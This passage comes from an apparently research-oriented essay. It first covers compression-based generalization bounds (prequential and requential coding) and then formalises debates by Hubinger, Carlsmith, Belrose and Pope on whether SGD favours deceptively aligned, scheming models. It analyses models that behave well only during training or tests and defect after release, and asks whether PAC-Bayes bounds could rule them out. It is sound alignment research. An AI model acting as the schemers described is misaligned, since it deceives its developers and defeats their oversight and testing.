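with the regret in nats, where P(Y) is the true probability of the labels and Q(Y) the probability that the prequential code gives them. Averaged over labels and seeds, the first term on the right is the KL from the algorithm-induced distribution to SGD's output distribution, and the second is a KL too, so it can't be negative. The average regret is therefore an upper limit on the expected code length of the weights under a prior that nobody can write down.

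Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels could have led to the same weights. The condition fails when the network fits badly, or when it memorises so much that its weights nearly identify the labels. They can't check the condition directly for a real network because T has no known formula.

Holding the images fixed also limits how informative the theorem is. If the images fully determine their labels, the labels cannot vary, and the expected code length of the weights is zero whatever the regret. The condition then requires the final network to give the training labels a probability of exactly 1. For clear photographs, the regret may therefore bound a code length that is already close to zero.

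Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying settings such as depth and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap between test and training loss and the gap in error. A direct estimate of the information in the weights correlated with these gaps at only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Yang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.9 or higher for the regret on CIFAR-100. Three badly underfitted networks there had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any code length.

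These correlations are less surprising than they look, because the code uses each batch as a test set before training on it. In the experiments, the last batch held roughly an eighth of the images, and its labels were encoded by a network trained on all the others. The regret per image is therefore the average loss on unseen training images, at various stages of training, minus the final training loss. The gap being predicted is the loss on unseen test images minus the same training loss.

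Yang and colleagues also derive generalization bounds from the regret. These bounds cover only a fixed, finite test set, formed by splitting one pool of examples at random, and they leave an extension to the true error as an open problem. A more serious weakness is that the algorithm-induced distribution depends on which images were in the training set, so the prior must also encode the split. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits. Even with zero regret and no training errors, the bound then allows the network to misclassify every test image. The bound is this weak for any sizes of the two sets, so the evidence for the regret comes from the correlations, not the bounds.

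### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, remove most of the waste from prequential coding by not insisting on the exact training data. They use two models that can generate data, such as language models. The *teacher* trains on real data. The *student* is the model that the code describes, and it trains only on text that it generated itself. The sender has both models, while the receiver has only the student's starting weights, its update rule and a shared random seed. Each training step works as follows:

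1. The student and the seed define a numbered list of candidate batches, all drawn from the student's current distribution.
2. The sender compares how probable the candidates are under the teacher and under the student, and accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch from its number, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

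The teacher usually trains on another batch of real data before the next step. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data.

The length of each message depends on how much the two models disagree. If a batch is 1,000 times more probable under the teacher than under the student, the sender has to look through about 1,000 candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes about 10 bits. Averaged over the teacher's batches, this logarithm is the KL from the student's distribution to the teacher's. The exact limit on the average message length is

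KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

with the KL in bits. The ten random digits now add almost nothing. Both models treat them as random, so any ten digits will do.

Suppose a model with 100 million weights trains on 2 billion tokens, and teacher and student differ by an average of 0.05 bits per token. The code then takes 2 billion × 0.05 = 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. If each batch has 500,000 tokens, there are 4,000 messages of about 25,000 bits each. The extra terms in the formula add about 34 bits to each message, which makes the code about 0.14% longer.

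Finding the accepted candidates would be infeasible, because the sender would have to search about 2^25,000 candidates for every batch. But a bound requires only that the code exists. To measure its length, Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the KLs. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also prove a limit on how much the real code length can differ from this sum, and estimate that limit at under 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

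Two changes to the teacher shorten the code further. The first averages the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student doesn't have to follow every small fluctuation. The second occasionally resets the teacher to the student's weights and trains it on real data until it regains its earlier loss, without updating the student in the meantime. The retrained teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

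### Bounds for language models

A shorter code gives a better guarantee through the language-model bound that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues proved. Let c be the code length in nats divided by the number of real training tokens, and V the number of different tokens. For a slightly smoothed version of the model,

expected loss ≤ training loss + c × ln V + (s + √2) × √c,

where s depends on the variance of the loss. In the invented case, c is 0.035. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ln V is 10.8, and the margin is 0.64 nats per token plus the variance term. The table compares this with other codes for the same model, assuming an average loss of 5 bits per token for the prequential code.

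| Code | Length | Margin without the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| Requential, 0.05 bits per token | 100 million bits | 0.64 nats |
| 4 bits per weight | 400 million bits | 2.0 nats |
| 32 bits per weight | 3.2 billion bits | 13.5 nats |
| Prequential, 5 bits per token | 10 billion bits | 40 nats |

The last two margins are larger than the loss of a uniform guess, so they are useless.

The measured results follow the same order. For models with about 100 million weights, trained on text or on images turned into sequences of pixels, the requential code used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. It was shorter than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets. Qiu and colleagues also trained models with up to a billion weights on web text. With 20 training tokens per weight, the requential bound was better than a bound based on 4-bit quantization, which had given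 the best previous results.

The comparison gives quantization an advantage. Qiu and colleagues counted 4 bits per weight without quantizing any model and assumed that rounding did no harm, whereas real quantization loses some accuracy. Their own bound had to include the student's training loss, while the quantization bound could use the training loss of a normally trained model. For small models trained on a lot of data, the idealised quantization bound was competitive with theirs.

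The requential bound improves as models grow. On text split into single characters, with 2 billion real tokens for every model, it fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as model size increased from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 tokens per weight, the margin at the largest size was 0.26 nats. Bits per weight also fell with model size, roughly as a power law. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap between training and test loss will shrink toward zero, but this is an extrapolation.

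For a given loss, larger models even had shorter codes in total. They learn more from each example, so the student needs fewer bits to reach that loss. Earlier compression bounds for image classifiers favoured models with fewer parameters, and this result suggests that this was partly due to the codes used. Qiu and colleagues note that larger models also take more computation to encode and decode, which may explain some of the improvement.

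The code can also detect memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was best after about one pass through the data.

### How close these codes come to SGD's bias

The requential code also defines a prior over training runs. If the receiver decodes random bits, each message picks one of the student's candidates at random, so the student trains on text drawn from its own distribution. In the real run, the text follows the teacher's distribution. By the chain rule, the KL between the two distributions over runs is the sum of the KLs between teacher and student, which is also the approximate length of the code. Unlike Luo and colleagues' prior, which predicts the next weights, this one predicts the next batch of data and leaves the weight update to the optimizer.

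This makes it the closest of all these priors to SGD's bias, and it doesn't require guessing which functions SGD favors. A solution gets a short code if the optimizer reaches it easily from data to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, even if its weights look complicated, and a long code if the optimizer can reach it only through data to which the student assigns very low probability.

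However, the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher that trained on real data. The student imitates the teacher but may end at different weights and behave differently on inputs that are rare in the generated text. If a developer wants to certify an existing model that did not learn from a teacher, the code describes only an approximate copy of that model.

The code also depends on the whole training run, not just the final weights. To measure its length, the developer has to train a student alongside the teacher, or alongside saved copies of the teacher from different stages of training. The code can't become shorter during training. If it uses 10 million bits for something the model learns and later forgets, those bits still count, though a direct description of the final model might not need them. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a better code could leave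 them out.

A more important problem for judging faithfulness is that the code length describes only one path to a network, while the network's prior probability is the total over all paths that lead to it. In the earlier example, SGD reaches network A for 90% of seeds and network B for 10%. Sender and receiver share the seed before the data arrive, so a run that ends at A and a run that ends at B can have codes of exactly the same length. In that case, the lengths could not be used to tell that A is nine times as common as B.

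We could instead choose the seed at random as part of the prior and add up the probabilities of all the runs. If all the codes had the same length, this would recover the 90–10 split. But a run whose code is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times as much probability. With codes of 100 million bits, the lengths probably differ between seeds by far more than 10 bits, so a few runs with unusually short codes would get most of the probability. The prior could then strongly favour B, even though it contains the exact optimizer that usually finds A.

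Qiu and colleagues' code also gives no prediction before training, because the teacher must first learn from the real data, and by then SGD has already selected a solution. Prequential codes can do somewhat better. Marty and colleagues used them to predict which clue a network would rely on, but their method requires knowing the candidate solutions in advance, having data that isolate each one, and training the same kind of network on each of these datasets.

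## How can claims that training favours deceptive or aligned goals be written as priors?

*Deceptive alignment* is a hypothesised case in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal, which it would pursue later. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that it is the default outcome of machine learning. Belrose and Pope (2024) estimate in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the chance of it arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Both claims concern SGD's inductive bias, so we can write them as priors and see which numbers they depend on.

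Hubinger separates deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a language model that has seen programmers make the same mistake many times may repeat it even if it could write the correct code, but it has no further aim. In an analogy he borrows from Ajeya Cotra, a child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want control of the business for their own purposes. The last group has strong reason to make as good an impression as those who want to help. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls models that resemble this last group schemers.

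### Equal fit leaves the odds to the prior

Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Developers can tell these two goals apart by moving the coin, but that test doesn't distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one, because a deceptive model that understands the task also goes for the coin during training.

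Let D be the deceptive models that fit the training data and A the aligned models that fit them. Bayes' rule gives

P(D | data) / P(A | data) = [ P(D) / P(A) ] × [ P(data | D) / P(data | A) ].

If every model in both classes fits equally well, the last fraction is 1, and the odds after training equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind don't change them. They match the odds of SGD finding a model from one class rather than the other only if the prior is faithful, and the evidence that SGD resembles random sampling is mixed.

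The verbal arguments treat deceptive and aligned models as fitting the training data exactly equally well, and this has to hold very precisely. If a deceptive language model's loss is higher by one millionth of a nat per token, perhaps because it uses some of its capacity for plans that don't help with prediction, the difference over 10 billion tokens adds up to 10,000 nats. That multiplies the odds of the deceptive model by e^−10,000. An equally small advantage for the deceptive model would multiply them by e^10,000.

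### Adding up code probabilities

One of Hubinger's two scenarios is *low path dependence*, in which similar training runs end at essentially the same solution, whatever happens early on. For this scenario, he compares three kinds of model that do equally well in training and asks which is simplest. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' goal as its own. A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A *deceptively aligned* model has some other long-term goal. Hubinger illustrates the three with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal all follow the Bible. Jesus does so because he shares God's values, Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Pascal because he fears hell.

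Hubinger then gives two versions of the argument. In the counting version, there is one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well for now. In the simplicity version, a model consists of knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and planning, so only their goals differ in complexity. An aligned model has to specify what the developers want, or a reliable way of finding it out, which takes more bits as the task gets more complicated. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, however complicated the task is.

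A description-length prior combines the two versions, because the probability of a class is the sum of 2^−L over its members, where L is a member's code length in bits. If there are N deceptive models with codes of length L_D and one aligned model with a code of length L_A, then

odds of deceptive to aligned = N × 2^−(L_D − L_A).

The prior favours deception when log₂ N is larger than the number of extra bits in each deceptive model's code. To use this formula, we need a particular code, a list of the members of each class, and the code length of each member. Hubinger's argument includes none of these. We also have to count the aligned class in the same way, because many models may implement the same aligned goal.

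### The odds with invented numbers

Suppose an aligned goal takes 120 bits to encode. A deceptive goal takes 100 bits, plus 30 for the strategic reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour in training. There are 2^15 (32,768) deceptive variants, all with the same code length. The knowledge and planning that all the models share cancel out.

Each of the 2^15 deceptive variants has a probability of 2^−130, so together they have a probability of 2^−115. The aligned model has a probability of 2^−120, so the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favour of deception.

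Deceptive models also need more computation to work out that behaving well serves their goal. If the prior penalises this extra computation by 8 bits, the deceptive total falls to 2^−123 and the odds become 1 to 8.

These calculations assume that the 100 bits fully specify each variant's goal. Suppose instead that they specify only what the goals have in common, such as "get as much of X as possible in the long run", without specifying X. Identifying one of the 32,768 variants then takes another 15 bits. Each variant takes 145 bits in total, so together they have a probability of 2^15 × 2^−145 = 2^−130. The number of variants cancels out, and the odds are 1 to 1,024 even without a speed penalty.

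| What the deceptive code includes | Total for the deceptive variants | Odds, deceptive to aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 130 bits, which fully specify the variant | 2^−115 | 32 to 1 |
| The same, with an 8-bit speed penalty | 2^−123 | 1 to 8 |
| 130 shared bits and 15 to say which variant | 2^−130 | 1 to 1,024 |
| The same, with an 8-bit speed penalty | 2^−138 | 1 to 262,144 |

We can account for the 15 bits by leaving X open and treating the whole class as a single 130-bit description, or by specifying X in each variant's code and adding up the variants. Both give 2^−130. If we leave X open on the grounds that deceptive goals need little specification, then also multiplying by the number of possible Xs would count the 15 bits twice. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to Belrose and Pope, arguing that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, because "the goal is"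 is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever bits come next can serve as the goal.

The 30 bits for strategic reasoning are just as uncertain. Hubinger says that deceptive models need more computation but not more complexity, because the reasoning happens while the model runs and needn't be stored in its weights. If he is right, the 30 bits drop to zero and the odds in the first row rise to about 34 billion to 1. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that this reasoning, including reasoning about when to stop behaving well, would need its own parameters.

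### The simplest goal and the other candidates

Hubinger compares the simplest goal in each class instead of summing the prior probability of every goal in the class, and he considers this a good approximation for simplicity priors. In the first row of the table, the simplest deceptive goal takes 130 bits and the simplest aligned goal takes 120, so his comparison would favour the aligned model by 1,024 to 1, although the sum favours deception. The approximation works better for the universal prior, which allows any program as a description. If a short program can list all the deceptive goals, then "the first goal on the list" is a short description of one of them, and that goal gets a substantial share of the class's total probability.

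Carlsmith points out that if SGD selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with an extremely simple long-term goal, such as maximising hydrogen, even if its training was all about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. One could reply that goals are easier to encode if they come up in training, but this would also shorten the code for the developers' intended goal, which comes up all the time.

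The odds of deceptive to aligned models also don't give the probability of deception, because training could produce other kinds of model. Carlsmith's comparison includes models that only seek reward within the current training episode, and models with a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour without any strategy. If reward seekers had a total probability of 2^−112 in the example, they would have about 89% of the three classes' combined probability, deceptive models 11% and aligned models 0.3%, although the odds of deceptive to aligned would still be 32 to 1.

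### Does counting also predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope object that the same kind of counting leads to a false conclusion. They use a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on new problems, so by counting them we would expect that the network can't generalise, but it does. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD's choice among the functions that fit is nowhere near uniform.

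Hubinger replied that we should count programs or settings of the weights rather than functions. A simple function has many implementations, partly because a short program leaves many other bits free to take any value. In the example, a uniform prior over functions corresponds to a code in which every function, including addition, takes 1.43 billion bits. A more reasonable code might describe addition in 500 bits, giving it a prior probability of 2^−500. A function that is wrong on at least half of all problems has a chance of at most 2^−992 of getting 992 randomly chosen problems right. All such functions that fit the examples therefore have, on average, a combined prior probability of at most 2^−992, which is far less than addition's, however many bad functions there are.

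This calculation answers the parody but doesn't refute the argument about deception. The training examples eliminate overfitting functions because those functions would probably get some examples wrong. A deceptive model gets every training example right on purpose, so it keeps all its prior probability. Generalisation on ordinary tasks is evidence that SGD's prior is far from uniform over functions, but it doesn't determine the odds between two classes of functions that both generalise during training.

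One reader tried to strengthen the empirical objection by returning to CoinRun. Langosco and others found that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue it. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes answers that such agents are far from being able to scheme, so the result is little evidence about models that can. He accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if strategic deception is ruled out for other reasons.

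### Using a prior without knowing which one is right

More generally, Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. A uniform prior over goals is therefore a substantive assumption about SGD and needs as much support as any other.

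Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer. He concludes that we should take the possibility seriously until we have a reason to rule it out. We can write this as uncertainty over several priors. Suppose we give equal credence to the priors in the first and third rows of the table. The first implies a 97% chance of deception and the third about 0.1%, so the average is 49%. To get the average down to 0.1%, we would have to be almost certain that the first prior is wrong. The conclusion therefore depends on how much credence each prior deserves, which we can't determine by counting possible goals.

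Belrose and Pope also apply their criticism to the hazy version. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form as inferring from "many more Xs than Ys" that Xs are much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. Any account of SGD's bias would be such a reason, so the two sides disagree mainly over how much we already know about that bias.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a goal that we can describe separately from the rest of it. They give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing administrators, because the part that scores the plans was trained on ordinary medical records and wouldn't give such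 plans the best scores. We can therefore predict little about what the system would do from its "goal" of avoiding lawsuits. If real models are like this, we would need a prior over whole networks instead of goals, and a rule for deciding from a network's behaviour whether it counts as deceptive.

### How much is a bit worth?

Carlsmith gives two estimates that suggest the difference in complexity is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the difference, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its developers want. The difference is therefore only the complexity added by turning a concept the model already has into a goal.

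In his second estimate, Carlsmith imagines the concepts as entries in a database and the goal as a pointer to one of them. With 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the aligned goal's pointer has roughly average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith offers this only as an intuition and stresses how uncertain such estimates are.

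As a description-length prior, however, a difference of 50 bits means odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1. Both descriptions of the difference are correct, but they assume it affects SGD in different ways. The argument Carlsmith finds most compelling is that SGD favours simple algorithms because they free up parameters for other uses, and 50 more parameters would hardly improve a trillion-parameter model. A strict code prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit, however large the model is.

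To compare these views, we need to know how much each extra bit of complexity lowers a goal's odds. Let the prior be proportional to 2^(−aL), where L is the goal's complexity in bits and a sets the strength of the penalty. A 50-bit difference then gives odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favour of the simpler goal if a = 1, but only 2 to 1 if a = 0.02. We can't infer how strongly SGD would favour one goal over another from the similar constant in Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound for random networks.

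Carlsmith also distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Hubinger measures the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program, which depends on the choice of programming language. Carlsmith often uses the number of parameters the network itself needs to implement that algorithm. He avoids a third sense, in which "simpler" just means "more probable".

### Penalties on computation

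Hubinger thinks speed is the only clear disadvantage of deceptive models. An aligned model can pursue its goal directly, whereas a deceptive one needs at least a couple of extra reasoning steps to reach the same action. To include this in the prior, we multiply each model's probability by a factor that decreases with the amount of computation the model does.

The form of the factor matters more than the number of extra steps. Suppose an aligned model needs 80 steps in a row and a deceptive one needs 88. A penalty of one bit per step puts the deceptive model at an 8-bit disadvantage, as in the worked example. A penalty of one bit per doubling of the number of steps reduces that disadvantage to 0.14 bits, which lowers the odds in favour of deception only from 32 to 1 to about 29 to 1. Hubinger says that speed in machine learning usually acts as a hard cap, because the size of a network limits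 how long its computation can be. A cap of 100 steps would not penalise the deceptive model at all, while a cap of 85 would rule it out.

He doubts that a strong speed penalty would be practical. When language models were trained to translate, test performance was worst at about the smallest size that could fit the training data and improved again for larger models. He concludes that real-world data follow simplicity more than speed, so developers will move away from speed bias as they look for models that generalise better. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the size of the network, not the number of steps in the algorithm it learned.

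In a later online discussion, Hubinger wrote that essentially all his hope about the biases of neural networks comes from their *not* being like an actual simplicity prior. Evidence that a description-length prior is faithful to SGD would therefore strengthen his case that training favours deception, unless the aligned goal has the shorter code. If he is also right that better generalisation means more simplicity bias, he has less reason for this hope as networks improve.

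Belrose and Pope suggest two other biases that would work against scheming. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming. Written as priors, these biases would penalise depth and sensitivity to the input. Belrose and Pope mention both only briefly and don't say how strong either is.

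Hubinger also considers penalising the *average* computation over all inputs instead of the maximum. He expects that a model favoured by this penalty would answer easy inputs directly and might be deceptive only on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. A prior based on this penalty has to give probabilities to models that are deceptive on only some inputs, so it can't treat deception as a yes-or-no property of a model.

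### Volume in weight space

We can avoid choosing a code by defining the probability of a class as the probability that random starting weights compute a function in it. This is the function prior summed over the functions in the class. It includes every way of implementing a goal, so an aligned goal no longer counts as a single possibility.

Carlsmith's count of parameters fits this prior well, because every weight that an algorithm doesn't use can take any value and so adds volume. But we also need to know how precisely each weight it does use has to be set. If an aligned goal uses 50 more weights than a deceptive one, and each of these has to lie within a sixteenth of its usual range, the aligned region is smaller by 4 bits per weight, or 200 bits in total. If each weight only has to have the right sign, the difference is 50 bits.

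Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to write a related argument as a formula. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one that fits the data slightly better. For n examples, the logarithm of the Bayesian odds in favour of the misaligned solution is roughly

n × (aligned loss − misaligned loss) + (λ_aligned − λ_misaligned) × ln n,

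where λ is the learning coefficient, which is higher for more complex solutions. The first term is negative, because the aligned solution has the lower loss, and the second is positive.

Suppose the aligned solution's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example but its λ is higher by 50. The Bayesian posterior then puts more weight on the misaligned solution until there are about 671,000 examples. A developer could therefore write a training objective whose best solution is perfectly aligned and still get a simplified version of it. That version could be a shortcut that follows the instructions in most cases, without being deceptive.

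For deceptive alignment in Hubinger's sense, the losses are equal, so the first term is zero and the odds grow as n raised to the difference in λ. If the aligned solution's λ is higher by 2, going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples makes the odds for deception 100 times larger. This is consistent with the earlier result that data can't change the odds between classes that fit equally well, because the regions here also include weights that fit slightly less well than the best ones. More data rule out these weights faster around the more complex solution.

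The formula leaves out constant factors in the volumes, which can amount to many bits. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that the Bayesian posterior concentrates on. They cite experiments by Carroll and others on small transformers, in which training first approached a simple solution that generalised and later moved to a more complex one that memorised. This resembles the change the formula predicts as n grows, but the experiments didn't involve goals or deception.

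### Probabilities for training paths

In Hubinger's other scenario, *high path dependence*, training runs can produce very different models depending on what happens along the way. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised quite differently after further training on the same data. Evidence for low path dependence includes networks that learn arithmetic erratically for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible.

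Hubinger's path argument starts from a model that has learned rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right in CoinRun. To become internally aligned, the model would have to perfect these substitutes before it learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complicated goal, because each improvement to the substitutes brings a smaller gain, so training would meanwhile improve the model's knowledge of the world too. Eventually that knowledge would capture what the developers want more accurately than the substitutes do.

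Training can then improve performance by making the model act on that understanding, in one of two ways. The first replaces the substitutes with a pointer to that understanding, which leads to corrigible alignment. The pointer may be wrong at first, as when a duckling takes the first thing it sees for its mother, and may need many corrections. The second turns the substitutes into long-term goals. Hubinger argues that this is a small change with a large and immediate benefit, because the model will then behave well as part of its own plans. After that, no goal performs better than any other, so training no longer favours changing the goal.

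We can write this as a distribution over training paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a kind of model is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Suppose the substitutes become perfect in time with a probability of 5%. Otherwise, training extends them into long-term goals with a probability of 70% and creates a pointer with a probability of 30%. The pointer needs five corrections, and each succeeds with a probability of 90%. If one fails, the model becomes deceptive instead. The results are

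- internally aligned: 5%
- corrigibly aligned: 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.9⁵ = 17%
- deceptively aligned: the remaining 78%.

The odds are about 3.6 to 1 in favour of deception, and they rise to about 11 to 1 if the pointer needs 20 corrections instead of five. Hubinger discusses the length of a path only in words, but here it is a number of steps, each with a probability.

The verbal argument omits other possible outcomes, but a probability distribution must cover them all, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Hubinger says that his three paths are not exhaustive and that a proper analysis would add up all the paths to each kind of model. We would also need the probability that training moves the model out of each final state. He assumes that all three states are stable, but if training can still change a deceptive model's goals, perhaps through a penalty on large weights, the 78% holds only temporarily.

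The step probabilities also depend on the task, the order of the data and the optimizer's settings. Hubinger makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, which a model might learn perfectly early in training. He guesses that language models trained only to predict text won't be deceptive, but he is less confident once developers train them further on human feedback. A distribution over paths can include this difference, whereas a fixed prior over finished models has to give the same odds of deception in both cases if the same models fit. But to use the path distribution in a PAC-Bayes bound, we would have to choose the step probabilities without the data used to evaluate the bound.

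### Could anyone measure these numbers?

Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that developers have to supply that many bits of selection towards an aligned model to overcome SGD's bias against it. If the number is 10, he thinks something like training several models and combining them might be enough. If it is 10,000, developers may have to change training fundamentally. He says the actual number is unclear. Carlsmith's 50-bit cap comes from an imagined database, and Belrose and Pope don't derive their 0.1% from a prior. None of them gives a measured value for the odds.

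The most direct measurement would be to train many models with different seeds and count the deceptive ones. At odds of 32 to 1 either way, a few hundred runs would give a useful estimate. But by assumption the two kinds of model behave identically in training, so the researcher would need another way to tell them apart. Hubinger suggests giving a model a false opportunity to misbehave, which he expects to expose some early deceptive models but not those clever enough to recognise the test. The alternative is to identify a model's goals from its internal workings, but he said in 2022 that nobody knew how to do this.

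Researchers who already had one model of each kind could compare the volumes around them, but the estimates would have to be extremely precise. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a small language model was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, and an error of 0.001% in that exponent would change the odds by a factor of 10^3,600. Odds of 32 to 1 correspond to a difference of only 1.5 in the exponent. Researchers can also estimate learning coefficients from data, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, but these leave out constant factors, which could easily be larger than the difference researchers want to measure.

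The code length of a training run is another possible source, but it describes only one path to a model, while the prior should reflect the total probability of all paths. Researchers would probably also have to train the deceptive model for the comparison deliberately, using different data or a different loss. The measured difference would then reflect that training as well as any inductive bias of SGD. Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of a normal image classifier with a poisoned one had the same problem. It is probably the closest existing measurement, although neither network had a goal to hide.

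## What could a PAC-Bayes bound prove about a deceptive model?

Nobody has measured how likely SGD is to produce a deceptive model rather than an aligned one. But researchers can compute PAC-Bayes bounds, and a developer might hope to learn about deception from a tight one. The bound limits how badly a model does on average, and its KL term limits how far training can have moved probability towards bad models.

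### A limit on average loss

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well until it sees a sign that its developers have released it, such as a news story dated after training ended. If the source never produces such a sign, the model has the same true loss as an aligned model, and an error bound of 1% would be correct for both.

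The source might also produce opportunities to misbehave, but only rarely. Misbehaving on one input in 100,000 adds 0.001 percentage points to a model's error, too little to noticeably change a bound of 1.4%, one of the tightest for image classifiers. A different prior wouldn't help either, because by Picard-Weibel's theorem, swapping the prior probabilities of two models with the same training error leaves the best guarantee unchanged.

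Ordinary safety tests have a similar weakness. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio calls them spot checks and warns that an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A PAC-Bayes bound covers every input the source could produce, including untested ones, but not inputs from a different source.

### What the KL implies about a set of bad models

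Let B be a set of bad models, such as all deceptive models. Let P(B) and Q(B) be the probabilities of B under the prior P and the posterior Q. If Q is SGD's output distribution, Q(B) is the probability that a training run produces a bad model.

If we record only whether a model is in B, the KL between prior and posterior can't increase. Writing q for Q(B) and p for P(B), we get

KL(Q||P) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

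The terms on the right that involve only q add up to at least −ln 2, and the term (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) can't be negative. That leaves KL(Q||P) ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

Q(B) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln 2) / ln(1/P(B)).

With a KL of 5,000 nats, showing that Q(B) is at most 1% requires ln(1/P(B)) to be about 500,000 nats, or 721,000 bits. Even showing that Q(B) is below 100% requires more than 7,200 bits. The arguments about goals involve far smaller differences. Carlsmith's imagined database gave a schemer an advantage of at most about 50 bits, and an 8-bit speed penalty reversed the invented odds in the worked example.

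Those examples left out the bits for knowledge and planning that all the models share. Including them raises ln(1/P(B)) and the KL by about the same amount. Suppose a model drawn from the prior fits the data with probability e^−4990, and one in a million of the fitting models is deceptive. If B contains only deceptive models that fit the data, ln(1/P(B)) is 4,990 + 13.8 = 5,003.8 nats. A KL of 5,000 nats then shows only that Q(B) is at most 99.94%.

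This weakness doesn't come from a loose derivation. In the same example, a posterior equal to the prior restricted to fitting models has a KL of 4,990 nats, and one restricted to deceptive fitting models has a KL of 5,003.8. The probability of deception is one in a million under the first posterior and 1 under the second, but the bound hardly changes: with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root margins are 0.2236 and 0.2239.

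A single compressed network without noise is slightly easier to handle, because it is either in B or not. If ln(1/P(B)) is larger than the KL, the network can't be in B. For a KL of 5,000 nats, it is enough for P(B) to be below about 2^-7200. This would rule out only that one network being bad and wouldn't show how often SGD produces bad ones.

A prior trained on part of the data can lower the KL to a few nats. With the 1.8 nats of Clerico and colleagues' image classifier, P(B) would have to be about 2^-360 to bring the bound on Q(B) down to 1%. But P(B) is then the probability that a network trained on half the data is bad, and proving that this probability is tiny would solve most of the problem.

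### If SGD samples from the prior

The Bayesian route assumes that SGD draws a network at random from the prior, restricted to the set F of models that fit the data. The probability of a bad model is then

P(B and F) / P(F).

The thousands of nats needed to fit the data appear in both probabilities and cancel. A difference of 6.6 bits is enough to reduce the probability of a bad model to 1%, compared with 721,000 bits in the KL argument. Under the invented prior that put the odds of deceptive to aligned models at 1 to 1,024, a run would produce a deceptive model about 0.1% of the time, if these were the only two kinds that fit the data.

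The price is that the prior must now be faithful, or nearly so. If SGD favours the set B by at most a factor c over random sampling, then

SGD's probability of B ≤ c × P(B and F) / P(F).

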